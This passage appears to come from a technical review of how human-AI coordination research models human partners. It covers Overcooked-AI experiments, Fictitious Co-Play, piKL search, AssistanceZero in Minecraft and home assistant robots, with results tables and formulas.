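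Bouzidi and colleagues attribute part of this to how consistent the predictions are over time. If the future a predictor ranks as most likely keeps changing, a planner that follows only that future has to keep changing its plan, even if the predictions are accurate on average. Autobot's predictions were the least consistent of the three main neural models, and it did badly with this planner. The planner that prepared for several futures was less sensitive to such changes. With only 50 scenes, each collision changes the collision rate by two percentage points, so small differences between predictors could easily be due to chance.

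Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo found a closer link between prediction and driving. As their models' prediction loss fell, their performance in simulated driving improved. The two results are compatible because Baniodeh and colleagues compared models trained with very different amounts of computing power, whereas Bouzidi and colleagues compared several good predictors whose errors differed by centimetres. The Waymo model also generates both the car's own movements and those of other road users, which leaves less room for a mismatch between predictor and planner.

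Bouzidi and colleagues' simulation also leaves out the central problem in Swamy and colleagues' merge, which is how other drivers respond to the car. To make the comparison fair, Bouzidi and colleagues replayed the other road users' recorded movements, so nobody slowed down to make room for the car. Correctly anticipating drivers' responses would therefore have given a predictor no advantage.

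## Cooking together: tests against imitation-based models

Two cooks sharing a kitchen have to coordinate their work, whereas drivers mostly try to stay out of each other's way. Overcooked-AI, a kitchen game built by Carroll and colleagues, has become a common test of how well an AI agent works with an unfamiliar partner. Researchers have used it to train agents with models that imitate human players, with a hand-built theory-of-mind partner, and without human data.

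### Five kitchens and a human proxy

Carroll and colleagues designed five layouts that make coordination difficult in different ways:

| Layout | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | There is so little space that the cooks easily collide |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for a different part of the work |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks block each other if they go round in opposite directions |
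| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can make and serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter is faster than carrying them round, but less obvious |

They split their recordings of human pairs in half and trained a clone on each half. One clone was available as a training partner, and they used the other, the human proxy, to test every machine.

Three of the machines had no information about people. One learned by self-play. Another learned in a population of three agents that trained with each other, and copies of the best agent replaced the worst. The third planned the best joint actions for both cooks, took the first step, and replanned after seeing what its partner did. It treated the person as a perfect optimiser, the extreme case of a theory-of-mind model.

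The other machines used the training clone. One learned by reinforcement learning with the clone as its partner, one planned around the clone's predicted actions, and one was the clone itself. When the reinforcement learner trained with a competent clone from the start, it tended to let the clone earn the reward alone, so in most layouts its training began with self-play and gradually introduced the clone.

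The self-play and population-trained machines scored very well with copies of themselves, but with the human proxy they struggled to match even the clone's score. The machine trained with the clone did much better, though not as well as one trained with the proxy itself.

The planners' results depended heavily on having the right model of their partner. The joint planner's score fell sharply with the proxy, largely because it planned for a partner that moved quickly and optimally, and the proxy was slow. A planner given an exact model of the proxy did well. But a planner that used the other clone to predict the proxy got stuck in loops and earned little or nothing. The two clones came from random halves of the same recordings, yet they differed enough to ruin the plan. Carroll and colleagues had made every agent in this test deterministic to keep the search manageable, so nothing could break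 a loop once it started.

### A floor in competition and a ceiling in cooperation

Carroll and colleagues used a small example to show why self-play suits competitive games better than cooperative ones, and the same argument holds more generally. Let V(π, ρ) be a machine's expected reward when it follows policy π and the other player follows ρ. Suppose self-play ends with a pair (π\*, ρ\*) in which neither player could do better by changing only its own policy.

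In a zero-sum game, the opponent wants V to be as low as possible. Since ρ\* is already the best reply to π\*, every other opponent leaves the machine at least as well off:

V(π\*, ρ) ≥ V(π\*, ρ\*)

In a cooperative game, the partner wants V to be as high as possible, so the inequality is reversed:

V(π\*, ρ) ≤ V(π\*, ρ\*)

In a competitive game, the score from self-play is therefore the least the machine can expect, because an opponent who plays unexpectedly can only help it. In a cooperative game, that score is the most the machine can expect, because a partner who plays unexpectedly can only hurt the team, with no limit on how much. The post *human ai collaboration*, by a co-author of the study, makes the same argument informally. It claims only that self-play should move towards a policy with this guarantee, and training may stop before reaching one.

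In the recordings of the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, self-play machines used only the top pot, and when a person filled the bottom one, the machine kept waiting for soup that never came. In Coordination Ring, a self-play machine usually acted as if everyone would go round in one direction, and it kept walking into people until they gave way.

### Testing with real people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online. Each person played all five layouts with one of three machines, trained by self-play, in a population or with the clone. The clone-trained machine scored highest in three layouts and about as well as the better of the other machines in the remaining two. Its lead across all the layouts was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play, p < 0.01 against population training). In some layouts, a person playing with this machine also scored higher than two people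 playing together.

The advantage was smaller than with the human proxy. One reason is that the two clones probably resembled each other more than either resembled a real person, which helped the machine trained with a clone do better when paired with the proxy. Another is that people could adapt during a game, while the proxy could not. In Cramped Room, the self-play machine always carried soup out by the same route, even if someone was standing in the way, and people learned to move. The proxy also imitated people poorly in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the clones scored well below the human average.

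The result also depends on which games are included. Many participants barely tried to cook and instead got in the machine's way, perhaps to find out what would break it. Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games, including these and some broken ones. With all the data included, the lead over population training remained significant, but the lead over self-play was not quite significant (p = 0.06). It was reasonable to exclude people who were not playing the game, but a machine sold to the public would also be used by people like them.

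These results do not show why the clone helped. It may have taught the machine how people cook. But clones also act more randomly than self-play agents, so they may have led the machine into a wider variety of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this second explanation unlikely because two other machines did badly with the proxy. The population-trained machine should also have benefited from variety, and the joint planner could handle any state. But they did not rule the explanation out, and a population of three similar agents offers little variety.

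### A theory-of-mind partner built by hand

A clone has only learned what people do in situations like the recorded ones. A partner that plans towards serving soup should act sensibly in any situation, so it might make a better training partner. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) built such a partner and tested this idea in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*.

Their partner already knows the goal, so there is no reward to infer. At each time step it lists the tasks that need doing, such as putting an onion in the pot or delivering a soup, and picks one. It then picks a movement towards that task. Adjustable numbers make both choices less than perfect:

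| Choice | What the designer can adjust |
|---|---|
| Subtask | How often it takes the most urgent task instead of planning for both cooks, how many tasks it plans ahead, whether it considers what the other cook is doing, and how often it keeps its current task |
| Movement | How often it pauses, whether it stops to think after each task, how often it gives way after a collision, whether it plans its path around the other cook, how often it acts at random, and its rationality coefficient β |

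The agent guesses what the other cook is doing by checking whether they are carrying a useful item or have one in front of them. If so, it assumes they will use the item and removes that task from the ones it considers doing itself.

The researchers fitted these numbers to recordings of people. On average, the fitted partner paused on about 60% of time steps, because people cannot think and press keys fast enough to move at every step.

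### Three kinds of unit test

Average reward says little about rare situations, and Knott and colleagues had found that results with real people varied too much to be informative without very large samples. They borrowed a method from software engineering instead. A *unit test* puts the machine in a specific situation where the right response is obvious and checks whether it responds that way within a time limit. They wrote three kinds of test:

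- **State robustness.** The kitchen is in an unusual state, and the right response is the same whoever the partner is. For example, someone has left a finished soup on a counter, and the machine should deliver it.
- **Agent robustness.** The right response depends on what the partner is doing. If the partner is blocking the onion supply, the machine should take an onion from a counter.
- **Agent robustness with memory.** The machine has to watch its partner for a while to know what to do. If the partner has stopped moving, perhaps because they have left the keyboard, the machine should take over their work.

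Knott and colleagues ran every test 50 times on four new layouts. They also ran the tests on their theory-of-mind partner to check that the tests rewarded sensible behaviour. The table gives this partner's scores with every ability at its maximum and with the fitted numbers, alongside the best clones' scores.

| Player | State | Agent | Agent with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory-of-mind partner, full ability | 86% | 95% | 75% |
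| Theory-of-mind partner, fitted to people | 81% | 74% | 53% |
| Behaviour-cloned partner | 21% | 45% | 29% |

No agent trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%. The theory-of-mind agent's 75% is surprising because it has almost no memory. Presumably, an agent that always does the most urgent remaining task will deliver an abandoned soup without working out why its partner has stopped.

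These scores show that the partner behaves sensibly, but not that it behaves like a person. The same researchers wrote the planner and the tests, and they discarded situations where the right response was debatable, so a planner that follows their idea of good cooking has an advantage. We also do not know how real people would score. Still, the difference between 81% and 21% in unusual states is large and is what we would expect if clones cope badly with distribution shift. This difference barely shows in average reward. With a mixed group of simulated partners, the fitted theory-of-mind partner scored 77.7 and the clone 71.8.

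### A sensible partner does not make a robust machine

Knott and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train machines with different partners. Besides running the unit tests, they measured each machine's average reward with 20 simulated partners it had not trained with. Half of these were clones and half were theory-of-mind partners.

Training with one theory-of-mind partner instead of one clone improved the machine's scores in unusual states. It did not improve the other test scores, and average reward was almost the same. Then the researchers changed how training games began. Instead of always using the standard starting position, they started each game from a state that had occurred in a recorded human game. This raised test scores with almost every kind of partner, and the advantage of the theory-of-mind partner disappeared. (The average hides some variation. Machines trained with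 that partner remained slightly better in two layouts, but were worse in a third.)

The reason is probably that a partner's good behaviour in an unusual state only helps if training reaches that state. If neither cook ever leaves spare dishes on the counters during training, for example, the machine never practises in a cluttered kitchen. Knott and colleagues had noticed that trained machines could fail when someone put irrelevant dishes on the counters. They suggest that a machine has no incentive to explore further once it has found a good way to earn reward. Starting training from states in human games makes it practise in situations it would otherwise avoid.

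In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, the driving study by Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues, the planner used the theory-of-mind model while driving, so the model could provide predictions in situations new to the car. In Knott and colleagues' experiments, the model was a partner only during training, and the machine then had to act on what it had learned. Their results are therefore not evidence against a machine that plans with a theory-of-mind model during the game.

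Starting from varied states also lowered average reward for machines trained with theory-of-mind partners, though it left average reward unchanged for those trained with clones. A designer who looked only at average reward would have rejected this change, even though it made the machines more robust.

### Was there too much diversity?

Since people differ, a machine might do better if it trains with a population of partners. Training with twenty clones worked better than training with one on both the unit tests and average reward, but training with twenty theory-of-mind partners was no better than training with one, and often worse.

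A mixture of ten clones and ten theory-of-mind partners gave the best results overall. It matched the clone population on the unit tests and earned a higher average reward. However, the partners used to measure average reward were also half clones and half theory-of-mind partners, which favours the mixture. The improvement also came entirely from one layout, a kitchen with a narrow corridor. Knott and colleagues describe their conclusions about training methods as preliminary.

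The researchers suggest that the theory-of-mind population was too diverse. Its members had very different habits, so learning to work with all of them may have been too hard, whereas the clones had all learned from the same recordings and differed only in their random starting weights. Some of the evidence fits this explanation, since a population with randomly chosen settings did better on average than one whose settings the researchers had hand-picked to be as varied as possible.

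The researchers also trained a machine with each of the twenty theory-of-mind partners separately, in Counter Circuit, and the results varied widely. They take this as support for their explanation, but it also suggests another explanation, that some of the partners were bad to train with. The single theory-of-mind partner in the main comparison had the settings that best fitted the human recordings, whereas the researchers chose most of the settings in the population by hand. Going from one partner to twenty therefore also meant using partners that fitted people less well. A population of partners that all stayed close to the fitted settings would help separate the two explanations.

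Two other results are hard to explain by diversity alone. Enlarging the theory-of-mind population, up to 500 partners, slowly improved every measure. The mixed population was also more varied than the population of clones, but its test scores were no worse. Knott and colleagues acknowledge that the machines might have handled the variety with longer training or larger networks.

### Training without human data

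*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method called *Fictitious Co-Play*, which begins with 32 agents that learn separately by self-play. Because they start from different random weights, they settle on different habits, such as which way to walk round a ring. The researchers save three versions of each agent: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. A new machine then learns a best response to all 96. The saved partners never change, so the machine has to adapt to them.

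The less skilled partners were essential. The next table gives the average number of soups delivered per game for machines trained with all three versions or with only the fully trained ones.

| Partner in the test | Trained with all three versions | Trained with fully trained versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

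Training with more partners also helped. With the human proxy, deliveries rose from 8.4 for a machine trained on 4 self-play agents to 10.6 for one trained on 32, then levelled off at 10.8 with 128. The machines could still learn the task with partners ranging from useless to expert. However, they trained for a billion time steps, whereas Knott and colleagues stopped after five million steps without an improvement in reward. The two studies also used different partners, so the comparison does not show why the theory-of-mind population did badly.

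Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with a changing sequence of machines. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play machine delivered significantly more soups than teams with machines trained through self-play, within a population, or with a clone (p < 0.001 for each). People also preferred it as a partner, though their preference for it over the clone-trained machine was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047).

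One possible reason is that people stand still much of the time. A machine trained by self-play never encounters a partner who does this in training, but one that practises with untrained partners does. The Fictitious Co-Play machine also used both pots about equally, as people did, while the others strongly preferred one. One participant said that some partners seemed to know how to move around them, while others got stuck until the participant moved.

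This supports the explanation, which Carroll and colleagues had thought unlikely, that a clone helps largely by making training more varied. But the clone was a weak baseline, because Strouse and colleagues trained it on about a third as many time steps per layout as Carroll and colleagues had used, and the machine practised with only one clone. Even so, the machine trained with a clone did better with people than the one trained by self-play. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining varied partners with human-like ones.

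Training without human data still involves assumptions about people. Every partner in the pool was trained to earn points for soup, and the half-trained versions stand in for people who want the same thing but are less skilled. This resembles the Boltzmann policy distribution, which also gives a machine varied partners that pursue a known reward. Strouse and colleagues warn that their method may produce poor partners if people approach the task in a way the reward does not capture.

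In the example of the cook who only wanted tomatoes, the machine that spoiled the soups with onions had been trained by Fictitious Co-Play. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* proposes adding partners with other preferences to the pool of training partners, even if those preferences earn fewer points. The designer then has to guess which reward functions people might have, much as in a theory-of-mind model.

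### More varied partners and kitchens

Later work found that machines can fail badly with partners who do only part of the job. *PopGen* (2026) tested several machines with an artificial partner that loaded the pot but never started it cooking. The self-play machine fetched about 22 dishes per game, but neither it nor the Fictitious Co-Play machine served any soup. The machine trained with PopGen's more varied population did start the pot, but served fewer than one soup per game on average. With partners who served soup but never fetched an onion, the PopGen machine put about five onions per game in the pot, while the self-play machine put in none.

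Practising in more states may not be enough either, because a machine may recognise every state and still misjudge what its partner intends to do there. *OvercookedV2* (2025) introduced kitchens in which the cooks cannot see everything. In one comparison, self-play machines averaged 154 points with the partners they had trained with and −55 with partners from other training runs. Machines that practised in a wider range of states still lost most of their score with unfamiliar partners in most layouts.

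The discussion under *human ai collaboration* explains why variety has limits. If you and another person must each say "heads" or "tails" and win only if you match, you can probably do it by guessing what a person would say. With an arbitrary partner, you have no basis for a guess. Some knowledge of people therefore remains useful in tasks with several equally good conventions.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained machines to handle several such conventions and tested them with 25 people. In Coordination Ring, its machine was the only one that scored higher with participants than an expert human did (p = 0.045). In nearly half of 5,000 situations from these games, one convention was more likely than all the others combined, so people often followed a recognisable pattern.

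Carroll and colleagues had also suggested training a single machine on many different kitchens, so that it could not rely on habits that work in only one. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both the kitchens and the partners. Its machine beat existing methods when paired with human proxies across the five original layouts, and with real people on Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trains a machine with varied, suboptimal partners and tests it with 40 people. The paper reports higher scores and fewer collisions per soup than rival methods.

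### Adapting during the game

A machine can also try to work out what kind of partner it has while they cook together. *CooT* (2025) trains a transformer to do this from the game so far. In its human study, participants played with seven machines in each of three layouts. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), people played four-minute games with an adaptive machine and two others. Most earlier tests used much shorter games, which leave a machine little time to adapt. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a partner by their current subgoal, such as picking up an onion, and reports simulated results for seven layouts.

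The person may also be adapting to the machine. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar et al., 2026) uses a game in which two cooks must agree on one of three salads over repeated rounds without talking. If both keep switching to whatever the other did last, they may never agree. The method starts with simple partners that each follow a fixed convention, trains a second group to adapt to them, and then trains the machine to work with that second group. Each group finishes training before the next one starts, so they cannot invent a private code together, as self-play agents sometimes do. In a study with 25 people, machines trained this way succeeded more often, and participants found them more responsive.

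This approach applies the level-k idea to training. It addresses a limitation of both clones and Fictitious Co-Play, which is that the training partners do not learn from the machine. It assumes that people adapt by reasoning about what the machine will do, though Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that people may adapt in other ways.

### The missing comparison

These studies provide little evidence on whether a reward-based partner model would work better with people. Strouse and colleagues compared their agent with agents trained by self-play, in a population, or with a clone. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, both rival methods in the human study had learned from populations of partners. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) includes a human study with teams of two and three, and its simulated tests compare self-play with three population-based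 methods. Knott and colleagues compared theory-of-mind partners with clones, but without real people. There still seems to be no direct comparison of these two kinds of partner with real people in Overcooked-AI.

*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a planning-based model on human cooks. The machine is given the goal and tries to infer which abilities on a list its partner has. For each possible combination of abilities, it simulates how the two cooks would work together and compares the result with what happened. Unlike a clone, an estimate of someone's abilities can carry over to a different task.

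The original version simulated only one optimal plan for each list of abilities, which made it unreliable. A person who never uses one side of the kitchen may be unable to reach it or may just prefer the other side, and a model that assumes optimal play can easily mistake one for the other. Tisnikar and colleagues therefore simulated a varied set of plans for each list. This estimated abilities substantially better than the single-plan version on 225 recorded games by 15 people. The analysis used recordings, so it did not test whether people would cook better with a machine that acted on these estimates.

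## Combining assumed goals with learned behaviour

A behaviour-cloned cook moves much like a person in a familiar kitchen but often gets stuck in an unfamiliar one. A planning-based cook keeps making soup in both, but faster and more efficiently than people do. Designers have combined the two approaches by switching between cloned and planning-based driving predictors, or by mixing both kinds of cook in one training population. They can also build both into a single model of the person, so that the assumed goal fills gaps in the recordings. How well this works depends on whether the model uses the goal only during training or also when making predictions.

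### Starting from optimal behaviour

A neural network usually starts with random weights, which amounts to assuming, before any training, that people act randomly. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) instead starts with a network that already performs the cooking task well. People generally act more like an expert than like a random agent, so the network only has to learn from the recordings how people differ from an expert.

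The procedure has three steps:

1. Train an agent by self-play across many different kitchens. Yang and colleagues used about 1.5 million small Overcooked layouts.
2. Copy the agent's weights into a new network and continue training by behaviour cloning.
3. Use the result as a model of the person, and train a machine partner with it by reinforcement learning.

They also tried freezing every layer except the last during the second step. The recordings can then change how the network chooses actions, but not how it represents the kitchen.

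The recordings contained 32,000 time steps from 40 kitchens, or about 800 per kitchen, whereas Knott and colleagues had used roughly 24,000 for a single kitchen. However, the "people" in the 40-kitchen recordings were simulated. A program picked the next task greedily, planned a route to it, and waited on half of all time steps, about as often as real players do.

Yang and colleagues then tested the clones in five other kitchens. The table gives their log loss and how well they cooked when paired with a copy of themselves.

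| Starting weights | Loss on training data | Loss in the test kitchens | Cooking in the test kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.34 | 1.60 | Served no soup at all |
| Self-play agent | 1.09 | 1.70 | Scored much closer to the simulated person |
| Self-play agent, all but the last layer frozen | 1.23 | 1.61 | Much the same, and better in the harder kitchens |

The losses in the test kitchens are similar, although one clone never served a soup. That clone's loss stayed down because it gave too much probability to waiting. We can learn little from these losses. Suppose a model always gave waiting a probability of 0.5 and each of the other five actions 0.1, regardless of the kitchen. Its loss would be −0.5 log 0.5 − 0.5 log 0.1 = 1.50, which is lower than all three (if they use natural logarithms, as is usual). Laidlaw and Dragan had the same problem with players who stood still.

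Machines trained with the better clones also scored highest with the simulated person in almost all the test kitchens, though sometimes by a narrow margin. A machine trained with the ordinary clone did worse than one trained by self-play, so a bad enough human model is worse than none. The self-play machine often forced the simulated person to change course, while those trained with the better clones stayed out of the way. In the easier kitchens, a machine that had practised in many kitchens outscored one trained in the test kitchen itself using recordings from it. Yang and colleagues suggest that varied practice helps reinforcement learning find a better policy.

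The simulated person was a favourable case for this method. It behaved like a competent cook who pauses a lot, so the clone mainly had to learn when to pause. Yang and colleagues report similar preliminary results with two other simulated people, who also made Boltzmann errors in their choice of task and movement. A person who always walks the long way round a counter would be a harder test, but the study did not include one.

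The goal affects this model only through its starting weights. In situations missing from the recordings, the clone's predictions probably stay close to what the self-play agent would do, but nothing in training checks that the clone is still trying to make soup. Enough recordings will override the starting weights. Yang and colleagues see this as an advantage over a small theory-of-mind model, whose wrong assumptions remain however much data the designer collects. The test kitchens came from the same family as the self-play kitchens, so the results don't show what the clone would do in a much larger kitchen. Predicting a cook with a different goal would require training a new self-play agent.

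### Searching for reward while staying close to people

A model can instead use the goal each time it makes a prediction. In a method called piKL, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, choose the policy π that maximises

Σ_a π(a) U(a) − λ × KL(π ‖ τ)

where U(a) is the expected reward of action a, and τ is a policy trained to imitate people. The number λ sets the penalty for departing from τ. This is the formula for costly deliberation with a default policy, where q = τ and κ = 1/λ, so the solution is

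π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(U(a)/λ)

When several players move at once, U(a) depends on what the others do, and their choices depend on this player's. The algorithm therefore simulates many rounds. It keeps a running total C(a) of what each action would have earned, and in round t it plays

π(a) ∝ exp((ηC(a) + tλη log τ(a)) / (1 + tλη))

where η is a learning rate. If we divide the top and bottom of the fraction by tη, the top becomes C(a)/t + λ log τ(a) and the bottom becomes λ + 1/(tη). As t grows, C(a)/t is in effect the action's average reward and the bottom approaches λ. The exponent therefore approaches U(a)/λ + log τ(a), which gives the solution above.

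To see the effect of λ, suppose a clone trained on our commuter's trips assigns probabilities of 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05 to the 10-, 11- and 12-minute routes. Roadworks then add four minutes to the 11-minute route.

| Penalty λ | Probability of the usual route before the roadworks | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Very large | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With λ = 0, the model is a perfect optimiser and the recordings have no effect. With a very large λ, it is the clone, and the roadworks make no difference. For values in between, both the roadworks and the habit affect its predictions.

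The table also shows that adding the reward made the prediction worse before the roadworks, when the clone's 0.80 was correct. The recorded trips already reflect how much the commuter cares about time, so the formula counts that preference twice. In familiar conditions, adding the reward can improve predictions only if the clone does not fully capture how the person pursues it.

That seems to be the case in chess. Strong players think several moves ahead, which is hard for a network to imitate without searching. Jacob and colleagues took clones that had each learned from about 10 million games between players of a similar rating and added *Monte Carlo tree search*, which repeatedly tries out promising sequences of moves. They did the same with a clone of professional Go players. The table gives the percentage of human moves predicted.

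| Players | Clone alone | With search, best setting | With search, weakest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.5 | 57.1 |

The improvement is at most 1.1 percentage points, but in chess it grows with the players' rating, as we would expect if better players plan more. If the penalty is too weak, the search predicts people less accurately than the clone does. The search improved playing strength much more than it improved prediction. At some settings it won more than 90% of its games against the clone and still predicted people better. Jacob and colleagues did not test these programs against people.

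Tree search does not quite follow the formula above, because it implicitly penalises KL(τ ‖ π) instead of KL(π ‖ τ). Setting the derivative to zero now gives

π(a) = λτ(a) / (c − U(a))

where c is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Bad options lose probability more slowly than under an exponential. After the roadworks, with λ = 1, the usual route would keep a probability of 0.15 instead of 0.03. Jacob and colleagues found that the exact form of the penalty mattered less than having a reasonable one.

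They tested the exponential version in Diplomacy, a game in which seven players move simultaneously. With λ = 0.1, it predicted people about as accurately as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of the clone. With λ = 0.001, it scored slightly higher than a search with no penalty and predicted people better. Two agents from earlier work, trained by reinforcement learning, predicted only 29% and 38% of people's orders. No setting of λ clearly predicted people better than the clone did, so in Diplomacy the assumed goal made the model a stronger player but not clearly a more accurate predictor.

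Since λ affects how well a simulated player plays, it can also represent skill. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) gives each simulated player a λ drawn from a distribution and trains a new policy on their games. Each player is always penalised for departing from the original clone, which stops the players from drifting away from human conventions. A machine partner then learns a best response to the new policy, with its own penalty for departing from the clone.

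The goal still constrains piKL's predictions in a new situation, but the learned parts limit its influence. As with any default policy, piKL can't predict an action that the clone rules out. In Diplomacy, the search considered at most 30 actions per player, chosen because the clone gave them high probability, and a network trained on human games estimated how good the resulting positions were. In a position unlike any in the recorded games, both networks could be wrong. The experiments had too much data to test this properly.

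### Helping someone build a house

For *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) had far less data. They recorded five people building 18 houses in total in a simplified version of Minecraft, a game in which players place and break blocks. In half of the recordings, an experienced player helped.

The aim was to train an artificial assistant. The player can see a blueprint of the house but the assistant cannot, and both earn a point for each correct change and lose one for each incorrect change. This assistance game has more than 10^400 possible goals, whereas earlier studies had used fewer than 20. A machine cannot store a probability for each possible house, so a neural network estimates each location in the 11 × 10 × 10 grid separately, giving a probability to each of ten block types.

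The network also predicts the player's next action, and a tree search uses both predictions to compare the assistant's options. If a block is correct with probability p, placing it earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so placing it is worthwhile on its own if p is above 0.5. The search can also account for how the player might respond.

The assistant trained with model-free reinforcement learning had to learn the goal and the right action from the same noisy reward. It mostly learned to do nothing, because a randomly placed block is usually wrong. Even after Laidlaw and colleagues changed the training to help it, it built only 7% of the house. AssistanceZero built 27% and reduced the simulated player's building actions from 200 to 158.

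The training requires many games with a simulated player, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the player. Two used no human data and learned only to build the house. One used the standard algorithm PPO with added randomness, to approximate Boltzmann rationality. The other used AlphaZero, which combines learning with tree search. Three more were clones, one trained on the recordings with help, one on those without help, and one on both. The last three each applied piKL to a different clone. The table includes the clone and the piKL model that used all the recordings.

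| Model of the player | Log loss on people building alone | House built after 10 minutes | House built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Reward only, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Clone with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real players | | 80% | 95% |

The reward-only models built much faster than people and predicted them very badly. The PPO model's loss of 12.23 is worse than the loss of about 10 for a model that gives equal probability to each of the game's more than 20,000 actions. A loss this high means that the PPO model was far too confident. Laidlaw and colleagues used a fixed amount of randomness and do not report fitting it to the recordings, the same weakness we saw in the Overcooked comparison with Boltzmann rationality. A fitted version would have done better, though we cannot tell how much.

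The clone predicted people's actions best, but in 10 minutes it built only about half as much as they did. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this shortfall to compounding error. Adding the search nearly closed the gap but made the predictions slightly worse. On the recordings, the clone gave the player's actual action a typical probability (the geometric mean) of 0.15, compared with 0.14 for the piKL model.

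Search improved predictions in chess, but here predictions are tested only in situations that people reached, where the clone is most accurate. Search helps when the model plays by itself, because it keeps the model working towards the house after the clone's mistakes have led to an unfamiliar state. This is good evidence that an assumed goal can make up for missing data.

Laidlaw and colleagues chose a penalty strength that roughly matched people's building speed. A weaker penalty made the model build faster than real players in the early stages and raised its loss to 2.28. A stronger one lowered the loss to 1.91 but made the model build more slowly than the players did. The researchers also had to smooth the search's output, because the search gives zero probability to any action it never tries, and a single such action in the recordings would make the loss infinite.

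They then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with piKL players did best overall, and those trained with the reward-only players did worst. Three of the eight test players were piKL models, which favours assistants trained with similar players.

### The assistant with real players

In the final study, sixteen people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate human helpers, in varying orders. To train this assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues generated 10,000 building sessions with a clone, trained a network that could not see the blueprint to predict the clone's actions, and then fine-tuned the network on the recorded helper.

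On a five-point scale, participants rated the human expert 4.0 for helpfulness, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the imitation-based assistant 1.7. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Participants liked how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

The imitation-based assistant learned to help from only half of the 18 recordings, so its poor rating may reflect the amount of data as much as the method. The study also used only one version of AssistanceZero, trained with a piKL player. It therefore shows that the whole approach can help people, but not that real people do better with an assistant trained with a piKL player than with one trained with a clone.

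It is also unclear how much the finished assistant still relies on the assumption that people pursue goals. In simulation, it did equally well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off its tree search and used only the network's immediate choice of action. The network had learned during training how building actions relate to houses, so it no longer needed to compute what a goal-directed player would do. A version without memory, however, built nothing useful, because most of the evidence about the house is in the player's past actions.

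The assumed goal therefore shaped the simulated player's behaviour, and training then encoded the results in the assistant's weights. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses, so it might work less well for someone building a bridge. The simulated player's search also assumed that the assistant would do nothing, so the assistant had little practice with players who deliberately leave part of the work to it.

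### Language models that propose the goals

Laidlaw and colleagues knew what a goal looked like, even though they could not list all of them. In a home, a designer may not know in advance which goals matter or how finely to divide them. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, use a language model to work this out from records of daily life. Their system, GAP, moves objects to where the user will need them, without being told what the user wants:

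1. The language model gpt-4o-mini reads each day's log, keeps a list of goals such as making a cereal breakfast, and labels the actions that belong to each.
2. For every goal, GAP counts how often this user follows one step with another. These counts give the probability of an action under that goal.
3. As the user acts, GAP updates 1,000 weighted guesses about which goals are under way. This approximates Bayes' rule, as in inverse planning.
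4. A transformer predicts which goals the user will start next, and when.
5. A planner chooses useful moves, and takes into account which of its earlier moves the user accepted.

In Baker and colleagues' version of inverse planning, a planner calculated which actions suit each goal, whereas GAP learns this by counting actions in the logs. GAP therefore uses goals to organise the behaviour it has observed, not to work out new behaviour. If the user has already put out the bowl, GAP can still predict the remaining steps of making breakfast. It cannot predict any steps for a goal that has never appeared in the logs, although a planner could work some out.

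### When the robot changes the data

Patel and Chernova compared GAP with two earlier systems, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, which predict the user's next actions directly from past routines. Researchers had tested both systems by comparing their predictions with recorded behaviour. On such recordings, SLaTe-PRO scored 0.63 and STREAK scored 0.68 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong moves and missed opportunities.

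But a recorded user cannot react to the robot. In a real home, a misplaced cereal bowl changes what the user does next, and the robot then faces a situation missing from its training data. Patel and Chernova therefore simulated three households, with two kinds of user that respond to the robot's moves. The *scripted* user follows a recorded routine, skips steps the robot has already done, and fetches misplaced objects when they are needed. The *adaptive* user is gpt-4o-mini, which accepts a move, undoes it, or puts the object somewhere else. SLaTe-PRO's score fell to 0.26 with the scripted user and 0.22 with the adaptive one, while STREAK's fell to 0.30 and 0.002, respectively.

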